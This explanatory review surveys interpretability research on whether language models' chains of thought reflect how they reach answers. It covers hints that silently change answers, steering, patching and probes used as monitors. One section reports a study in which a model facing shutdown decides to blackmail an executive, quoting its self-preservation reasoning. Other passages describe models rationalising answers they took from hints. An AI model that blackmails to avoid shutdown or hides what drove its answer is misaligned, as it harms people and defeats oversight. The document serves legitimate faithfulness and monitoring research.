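The accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and how it worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4, come from attribution graphs. These diagrams show what contributed to a model's next token, and by what route. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. The neurons are hard to interpret directly because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained another network to reproduce the output of these blocks using units called features. The training penalised errors. It also penalised having many features active at once, which favours features with a recognisable role, such as responding to Texas or to sums ending in 5.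 The network for Haiku has 30 million features.

Substituting the features for the neurons produces a replacement model, which imitates the original imperfectly. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original model found easy.) To study a single prompt, the researchers close this gap by adding the remaining errors back as fixed terms and reusing the original model's attention patterns. The replacement then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another reduces to a product:

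A = a × w

Here, a is the activity of the earlier feature, w is the strength of its connection to the later one, and A is the weight of the arrow between them. The weights of the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its activity, provided the sum passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the parts that matter most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

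The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated the ones for California, and the model output "Sacramento".

Lindsey's team used the same method on three calculations that Haiku had written out. One needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model took the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the case in which Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Finding no calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method misses a lot. The team note that the model might have favoured digits that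 are common in cosines when it guessed.

In the remaining case, the user suggested the answer 4. The model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the graph showed paths from the user's 4 and from that 5 to the intermediate value, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The cosine is about 0.755, so a reader who checked this step to one decimal place would have found no error.

When Lindsey's team suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model's response moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number, but in the square-root problem it kept the correct answer, with some second-guessing. This second test shows that the suggestion drives the answer in the cosine problem, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph also shows that the model derived a step of its working from the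 conclusion that step was supposed to support.

The method gives Lindsey's team satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from the successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem, so their task was much easier than auditing a model for an unknown fault. Since the method copies attention patterns without explaining them, it shows that the user's 4 entered the calculation but not why the model used it. The cases prove that a language model can work backwards from a suggestion while appearing to calculate, but they can't show how common this is in Haiku, which dates from October 2024, or in any later model.

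### Predicting whether a hint changed the answer

Interpreting graphs by hand is too slow for checking thousands of answers. Lindsey's team suggested looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for such a sign.

They gave three open models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written into the conversation as the model's own, or a formatting tag that named the correct choice. Mirtaheri and Belkin then labelled each response by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, as in these examples:

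| Label | Answer without hint | Option hinted | Answer with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B | B |
| Resistant | A | B | A |
| Aligned | B | B | B |

A resistant response is easy to recognise from the hinted run alone, since its answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses both end at the hinted option, so the answer doesn't distinguish them, and the chain of thought may not either. For expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin used a keyword search to exclude responses that mentioned the hint, so that the detectors had to work on responses that didn't mention it.

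Their probe, called a Recursive Feature Machine, compares a new set of activations with labelled examples and learns which differences matter. It measures the similarity of two activation vectors x and x′ as

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. After fitting its predictions, the probe updates M to give more weight to directions along which those predictions change sharply, then fits them again. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten such rounds. This generally worked better than a linear probe, especially before the model had written anything.

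Before the chain of thought began, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the test and the type of hint. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain some early evidence that a hint will change the answer, but this evidence is weak at the lower end of the range.

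For comparison, Mirtaheri and Belkin used GPT-5-nano as a text monitor. They gave it the hinted prompt, a description of the hint, the full chain of thought and the final answer, and asked whether the model would have chosen differently without the hint. On the harder task of separating motivated from aligned responses, probes applied before the chain of thought did about as well as the monitor with the complete text. Probes at the end of the chain did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one science question, a tag naming option B led Qwen to switch from A to B and argue for B without mentioning the tag. The monitor judged that the hint had not changed the answer, but the probe's score for the hint having changed it was 0.954.

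This comparison favours the probes. GPT-5-nano is a small model given only instructions, while each probe was trained on thousands of labelled responses from the model it was tested on, to the same kind of question and hint. A stronger monitor, or a text classifier trained on the same labels, might narrow or close the gap. Someone using a probe on a deployed model also wouldn't know in advance which kind of hint to train it for. The largest of the three models has only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the comparison would turn out for a leading model.

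The labels also don't fully separate responses that relied on the hint from those that didn't. In an aligned response, the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, but it may still have taken the answer from the hint. In a motivated response, the hint contradicts the answer the model gives without it. Since that answer is often correct, a probe could do well partly by detecting that the hint is wrong. Detecting bad hints would be useful, but it wouldn't measure the model's reliance on them. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and leave the question open.

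Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. When Qwen answered MMLU questions that came with an expert's opinion, a probe at layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the chain of thought. In the middle of the chain, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

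The dip doesn't mean that the model lost the hint, because the probe reads only one token at a time and attention can still retrieve the hint from the prompt. The later rise doesn't show that the model followed the hint, either, because recovery at the end was also high when the model rejected it. Considering a hint before rejecting it requires the same information as following it.

### Removing and inserting evidence

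Users more often give a model documents and ask for a judgement than attach an answer tag to a quiz question. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested the more common case with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which reads news articles, predicts an outcome and states how likely its prediction is to be right. The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals.

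In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the article had apparently affected the forecast but not the argument for it.

The model disclosed the influence of misleading evidence much more often. The researchers inserted a false article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the article's evidence on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7%. It accepted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions. Inserting an article and removing one are different tests, so this low rate doesn't invalidate the 23% figure. But it suggests that hidden influence comes less from the model concealing a source than from forecasts depending on many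 sources without the text showing how much each one matters.

A probe followed these changes better than the text did. The researchers had trained it to predict whether a forecast would be correct, then measured how far its reading moved when they altered the evidence. Across 1,792 cases from both experiments, the size of the probe's shift had a Spearman correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift, where 1 would mean that larger shifts in one always went with larger shifts in the other. For changes in the reasoning text, the correlation was 0.215. In the 107 cases where the text hid the change, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

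The gap between 0.565 and 0.215 overstates the probe's advantage. The figure for the text comes only from the experiments that removed articles, while the figure for the probe also includes those that inserted them, where the model was much more transparent. The researchers also measured changes in the text by comparing words and character sequences. If the model replaced "likely" with "unlikely", the argument would change completely but the text would score as almost identical. They averaged each forecast over only three runs, so some movements of 5 points are probably chance. The 78.5% figure comes from a single experiment, so it avoids the first problem but not the other two.

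The paper calls the probe a lie detector, but using it as one requires running the prompt with and without the article, and those two runs already show that the forecast changed. The probe also shows that the activations reflect a change that doesn't appear in the wording. From a single run, it can estimate how likely the forecast is to be correct, which is useful but doesn't show which article the model relied on.

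### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

Even without a hint or article to vary, researchers can check whether a model has an answer before it starts reasoning, and whether that early answer determines the final one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them trained as reasoning models. They asked the models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about a footballer was plausible or whether a story contained an anachronism.

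They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no" to get a direction, w. The more closely the activations for a new question pointed along w, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes". The table shows how well the probe predicted the models' answers and how much writing a chain of thought changed the models' accuracy on average.

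| Task | Probe AUROC across the five models | Average change in accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues observe that the probes tend to do worse where written reasoning helps more, as one would expect if the model works out the answer while writing. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because the chain of thought helped almost as much there as in logical deduction, yet the probes could usually predict the final answer easily in advance.

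A model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still depend on the reasoning. On the sports questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.956. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis in 50 responses that had been correct, the model changed 52% of its answers. This was an extreme case, since in 18 of the 20 combinations the same replacement changed at most 20% of answers.

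Knowing an easy answer at sight doesn't necessarily mean a model is rationalising. A model may recognise the 5-12-13 triangle but still give whatever answer its written steps produce, in which case the early answer plays no part in the final one. Cox and colleagues address this possibility with a causal test. If changing the model's early answer also changes its final answer, they argue, the model isn't simply following its derivation.

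Their test used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations x at one layer with

x′ = x + αw,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They applied this to questions that the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

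Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random vectors, which served as the control. The difference was largest for the two biggest models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random steering. The control matters because a model too disrupted to reason will guess, and guessing between two options changes about half the answers. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a workshop abstract for the same research, reports that steering changed answers in over 50% of cases, but that figure means little without the control result. The full paper says only that steering "often" changes answers.

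The steered models justified their new answers in several ways. One model normally judged "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" implausible, but when steered it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model invents a false premise and then reasons correctly from it. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

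Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason, because it has to find a falsehood that supports the required answer. They also argue that cases like the limes show that the answer can change without the written reasoning causing the change. Both arguments have some force, but neither type of response was the most common. In a random sample of 200 steered responses classified by GPT-5-mini, 108 had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 were confabulations, and 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The incoherent responses became more common as steering grew stronger, which suggests that part of the effect comes from damage to the model.

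The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes". That would explain the limes example without any early decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say a better test would stop steering before the answer. Confabulation also does not require a decision made in advance. When the researchers converted the probe directions into words, they often found general concepts such as "impossible" and "inappropriate". A constant push towards "plausible" might lead a model to write one plausible-sounding premise after another and then draw the natural conclusion.

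So this reply only partly answers the objection. The experiment shows that information available before the reasoning lies along a direction and that steering the model along it can change the answer, but not that an unsteered model decides first and argues afterwards. Cox and colleagues take no position on whether they altered a commitment. They also point out that relying on an early answer is a sensible use of limited computation when the answer is right, because it can protect the model from a mistake in its reasoning.

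In the forecasting study, when a 32-billion-parameter version of the model gave a wrong answer without reasoning, writing a chain of thought corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model considered, so these results don't necessarily show that it was arguing towards an answer chosen in advance.

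### Reasoning models

Reasoning models may behave differently, since their training rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one of them, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse except on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the random vectors did. The researchers suggest that such models work out more of the answer while writing the chain of thought.

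*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an external tool before they begin reasoning. On two sets of requests, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token. The probes became less accurate early in the chain of thought but recovered by the end, and their first and last predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

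Steering at the strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction of the push. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen answered that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same mismatch, went through guesses about what the user might want, and ended by calling it correct to set the volume to 100.

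Steering changed the model's decision more often with thinking on. On one set of requests where Qwen had previously declined to call a tool, steering made it call the tool in 62% of cases with its thinking mode on and 29% with it off. In the extra text, the model may generate reasons for the call that make the call more likely. But as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, the vector was applied throughout generation, so a longer chain also meant more steered tokens.

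*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case where a model's decision to intervene or hold back seems to form during the reasoning. In the version that reasoned first, probes predicted the choice little better than a text-only baseline for most of the chain, but their AUROC rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. Information about the type of intervention was strong at first and then faded, which suggests that the model identified the problem first and decided later whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position in the prompt reached 0.997 before the model wrote anything, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline.

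Any early reading has to be compared with that baseline, because when the request makes the right decision obvious, a probe can predict it from what the activations encode about the request, whether or not the model has decided anything. Many tool-use questions are like this, because a glance at the list of tools shows whether any fits. In *Why2Speak*, the large gap between the probe and the text makes this explanation unlikely for the version that didn't reason. For the version that reasoned, there was no gap through most of the chain, which supports the view that it was still deciding.

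## How can one test whether the written steps affect the answer?

To find out whether a step affects the answer, researchers have to change the step, or the activations that encode it, and see whether the answer changes. Reading the activations isn't enough, because they can contain information that the answer doesn't depend on, as seemed true of the carried digits that Dalton's probes detected. A step can also matter without changing the readout, as when a model in Li's study derived 16 before it showed up in the logit lens.

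The simplest test is to edit a written step, such as changing the triangle's long side from 13 cm to 14 cm. If the model still gives the old perimeter, it may not have used that step. But it may also have recalculated the side from the question, taken it from another line, or noticed the mistake. Researchers have designed several tests to distinguish between these explanations.

### Scoring one step at a time

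Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each step a True Thinking Score (TTS), based on how much changing the step shifts the model's confidence in its answer. They add a small random amount (up to 3 in either direction) to the numbers in the step, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and force the model to answer straight away. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

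N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

Here y* is the answer the model gives after its full chain of thought. N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. S measures whether the step can lead the model to y* when the earlier steps are unreliable. The absolute values make a step that misleads the model count as much as one that helps.

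Suppose the step is "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", and the model's confidence in 30 is as follows:

| Earlier steps | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.04 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.32. Altering the step has little effect when the earlier steps are intact, because the model can do the sum itself. Testing only this case would not show that the model can use the step.

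Most steps score far lower than this. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7, and those few account for most of the average. Zhao's team call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. A later revision of the paper covers newer models on a set of competition problems. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and they were mixed in with influential steps.

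These shares probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score misses any effect the step has through later steps. A line that correctly sets up an equation may score near zero because the model can't solve the equation yet, even if everything afterwards depends on it. Later steps do tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes.

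The researchers also tested the score by deleting steps. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. This supports the score, though the remaining half may often have included the line that states the answer. Training a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains cut the average length of its own chains from 732 to 488 tokens, with no loss of accuracy on the same type of problem. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper reports 66%.

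Self-checking steps, where a model writes that it will verify its result, can also score near zero. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked it. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also altered. But the alterations changed only numbers, so the earlier text still ended in "cot x" and the model could copy the answer from there.

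A low score also does not prove that a check is fake, since a check that confirms a correct answer has nothing to change. The more worrying cases are those where the earlier steps contained errors, the check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

### Steering a model towards or away from a step

Zhao's team also looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether a model uses a step. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They call the result the TrueThinking direction. Adding it to a step's activations at one layer should make the model use that step more, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the step.

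The researchers tested this on steps with altered numbers. In the engagement test, they added the direction in cases where the model had answered correctly despite the altered step, to see whether the answer became wrong. In the disengagement test, they subtracted the direction in cases where the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, to see whether the answer became right. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of competition problems, adding the direction changed 55.0% of answers, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same length. Subtracting it changed 55.7%, compared with 26.9% for the random vector. The direction also worked on two sets of problems that the researchers hadn't used to derive it.

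Steering a model toward self-checks that were correct but that it had ignored recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. Steering also increased the model's attention to the steered step, which may explain the effect.

The evidence is stronger for engagement than for disengagement. For a small Nemotron model on AIME problems, subtracting the direction corrected 91.2% of wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 76.5%, so almost any disturbance could correct the error. The results also come from whichever layer worked best. In the engagement test, any wrong answer counts as a success, even though a model that followed the altered step should reach the specific wrong answer that step implies.

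### Replacing a step inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, require exactly that. They use activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run. Their prompts list facts about invented names, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reaches. A simple version might contain these facts:

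- The friend of Tavo is Merel.
- The rival of Merel is Sunt.
- The rival of Pilk is Gorv.

When asked for the rival of Tavo's friend, the model writes "Merel" as its first step and then answers "Sunt". The researchers also run a version of the prompt in which Tavo's friend is Pilk, and save the residual stream activations at the point where the model writes "Pilk". In the original run, they then replace the activations for "Merel" with the saved ones at a single layer, leaving the prompt and the written step unchanged. If the model uses what the step encodes, it should now answer "Gorv", Pilk's rival. Any other wrong answer would show only that the patch had disrupted the model.

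In Qwen3-4B, patching a step at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt that determines the step did so in 83% of cases, so 76.9% is close to the highest rate one could expect from this method. Patches made after the answer had no effect, as expected.

Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, more often than patching did. In cases that allowed a direct comparison, the difference was 11.4 percentage points. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two-fact chains compared with 6.6 points for six-fact chains.

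Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. The two methods do disagree, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up "Merel" from them, whereas editing the text changes the input to "Pilk" for every layer. Patching also failed 17% of the time on the fact in the prompt, which the model surely needed. A model that follows an edited step is relying on the written text, and the test was meant to measure that reliance.

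A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its written steps as problems got longer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases for two-fact chains but 29.7% for six-fact chains. The rate for text editing was 9 to 19 points higher throughout. This model produced usable runs on only 120 of 250 problems, so the figures for long chains are less certain. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

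### Shared features, later steps and unlearning

Another approach asks whether a model relies on the same internal concepts with and without written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features like those in Haiku's attribution graphs. They record the features at the point where the model gives its answer, once when it answers directly and once after a chain of thought. They then remove the features that were active both times from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

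Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

Here ŷ is the answer, r is the residual stream, and r′ is the same vector without the shared features. Averaged over layers, Δp ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across five models on easy science questions, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Removing the same number of other features usually had a much smaller effect. The overlap between the two sets of features predicted Δp poorly, so overlap alone is weak evidence of what drives the answer.

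A high Δp shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning, but not that the written steps contributed anything, because the direct run has none. Wang's team found similar effects when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, but again only at the point of answering. Some of the shared features may simply make the model more likely to write the letter B. The team tried to rule this out by identifying features that respond when the model reads a B, but different features may be active when it is about to write one.

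Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, test the text itself, and ask whether later steps matter less. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure the model's margin m, which is how far its raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best alternative. Their measure is the percentage by which the margin falls:

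NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupted) / |m_clean|

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the result is 75. On GSM8K, the average was 96.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Δp for a version of the same model was only 0.037. The two results are compatible because, if a model does its arithmetic in writing, its answer will depend heavily on the text and have little in common with a direct guess.

The results from Ye's team don't consistently show the pattern they report, in which a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and further steps add little or do harm. Across three models and three tasks, only three of the nine peaks fall in that range. For two of the models, the peak on a set of logic puzzles came at the last of 16 steps, so no decline followed. The design also makes any decline hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a low value may mean that the earlier steps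 were already enough to determine the answer.

Gemma 2 9B solved 99% of the logic puzzles, but its average NLDD was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma's answers don't depend on its reasoning. But if the text had no influence, the value would be near zero. A large negative value means the text did affect the model, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

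Another weakness of editing text is that the model's weights may still contain the information the researcher removed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove it from the weights. They train the model to make the content words of one step less likely, while changing its behaviour on other steps as little as possible. Then they ask the question again without a chain of thought. They count the step as faithful if the answer changes, and a chain as faithful if at least one of its steps is.

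For Llama 3 8B on a set of difficult science questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 39.6% of chains, while putting a mistake in the text changed it for 16.2%. Unlearning changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test. Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning figures as lower bounds, because unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

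Accidental changes could also inflate the share of chains counted as faithful. When Llama 3 8B unlearned a reasoning step for a question from StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 4.3% of its answers to other questions in the set changed. If each of five steps carried that risk independently, about 20% of chains would count as faithful by accident, compared with the measured 30.7%. The true error rate is probably lower, because some of those other questions may have needed the same knowledge, but it could still be substantial.

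The unlearning test also applies only to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava note. Wang's team use the same restriction. It excludes every question where writing the steps changed the answer, which is where the steps most clearly matter. Unlearning can still show that a step states something the model also relies on when it answers directly.

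### Repeated ideas and unfamiliar text

If a researcher deletes an idea from a chain of thought, the model may write it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model decides to blackmail the executive. The researchers deleted a sentence from the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If a similar sentence appeared, they deleted that one too and continued from there, until the idea no longer came back. They then compared the model's decisions with and without the idea.

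When they deleted each sentence only once, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept the ideas out completely, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the others. The model's statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on whether it resorted to blackmail.

An edit can also fail because it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Macar's team inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other reasoning chains had little effect on the decision, while sentences the model had generated at that point in its own reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Part of the difference may be content, since a sentence generated for that point can be more specific than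 a generic warning. Even so, a handwritten edit that fails is only weak evidence that the model ignores that kind of reasoning.

The tests deal with these two problems in different ways:

| Test | Other routes to the same answer | Unfamiliar text or activations |
|---|---|---|
| True Thinking Score | Tests the step again with earlier numbers altered | Makes only small changes to numbers |
| Activation patching | Lets the model rewrite every later step | Uses activations from a real run, though they contradict the text |
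| Shared features | Removes all shared features together | Compares the effect with removing other features |
| Corrupting and cutting | Deletes all later steps, but keeps earlier ones | Rejects edits that the model rates as too improbable |
| Unlearning | Weakens the knowledge in the weights | Leaves the text alone, but may damage other knowledge |
| Resampling | Deletes the idea each time it returns | Uses only text the model generated |

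Resampling handles both problems best, but it is expensive. Macar's team generated 100 continuations for each sentence they tested.

They also used it to study hints that a model follows without mentioning them. They took chains of thought that a model had written with a hint, and gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So the written steps affected the answer, even though they concealed where the bias came from. This clearly illustrates Barez and colleagues' point that a chain of thought can help cause the answer without being faithful.

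### When a model recovers from an edit

If the answer stays the same after someone edits the reasoning, the model may have corrected the edit. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They changed each model's reasoning at one of five points, then had the model continue from that point eight separate times. The changes included false mathematical facts, wrong steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in more than half of the continuations.

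The text after the edit often shows how the model handled it. When the researchers inserted a sentence about the abolition of slavery into a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", said the sentence was unrelated, and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more common right after most types of edit and went back to normal within about five sentences. A test that recorded only the final answer would have found no effect, even though the edit changed what the model wrote next.

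Models reasoned for longer when recovering from an edit. For the median model, a Wikipedia passage made the rest of the reasoning 158% longer, and a wrong step made it 16% longer. Adding the word "Wait" after an edit helped models recover, mostly by a few percentage points. The largest gain was about 20 points, when the edit had started the model on an unrelated topic early in its reasoning.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the meaning of the steps. The rewritten text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on the content of the edited step, because a change of style alone can alter the answer.

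Models don't always recover this well. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports that models could identify most unhelpful thoughts but often continued with them when researchers inserted them into the models' own reasoning. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones after short, irrelevant insertions. Von Recum's team made recovery easier by using problems that every model had already solved and reasoning that was on course for the right answer. The share of unchanged answers that reflect recovery will therefore depend on the model, the problem and the edit. Researchers can check for recovery only if they let the model keep writing. The True Thinking Score forces an immediate answer, which removes the text in which a correction would appear.

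## What happens when one intervenes while the model is reasoning?

Editing a reasoning step or patching its activations can show what an answer depends on. Researchers have also used such interventions to try to fix fake reasoning while the model is writing, without retraining it. "Fix" can mean three things here, and a method that achieves one may not help with the others.

Suppose a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and adds that the answer is 33. The model settles on 33 immediately, then writes a page of reasoning to support it without mentioning the user's suggestion.

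- Removing idle text would cut most of the page. The answer would still be 33, and the reader still wouldn't know where it came from.
- Disclosure would make the model write that it took 33 from the user. The answer would still be wrong, but the reader would have a reason to distrust it.
- Sound reasoning would make the model work out the third side, add up the sides and answer 30.

| Intervention | Aim |
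|---|---|
| Stopping the model once a probe is confident of its answer | Removing idle text |
| Steering the model towards shorter reasoning | Removing idle text |
| Steering the model towards mentioning a hint | Disclosure |
| Steering the model along a "correctness" direction | Sound reasoning |
| Telling the model to check its steps, or taking a vote among several responses | Correct answers, by whatever route |

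### Stopping early

Boppana and colleagues used their attention probe to cut unneeded text from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At every token, the probe gives a probability for each of the four answer options. Once the highest probability reaches a chosen threshold, generation stops and that option is used as the answer, instead of one written by the model.

The threshold is only useful if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The probe for R1 was close to calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

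With a 95% threshold on MMLU, stopping early saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. (If a model normally scores 90%, keeping 97% of that means scoring about 87%.) The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't give the thresholds. These figures probably come from different thresholds, since a lower threshold stops the model sooner, which saves more tokens but increases the risk of error.

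That risk arises on questions where the model would have changed its answer. On the Python question, for example, an 80% threshold would have stopped R1 before it corrected itself and returned the wrong answer. A threshold that suits one model may also fail on another. For GPT-OSS 120B, the probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, possibly because the team had not trained it on that test.

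Half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond were dispensable, even though R1's reasoning there looked genuine by the team's own measure. Both can be true because text can be unnecessary without being misleading. If R1 works out an answer, writes it down and then checks it for another page, the answer is available from both the probe and the text halfway through. Stopping at that point saves half the tokens, even though the text always matched what the model had settled on.

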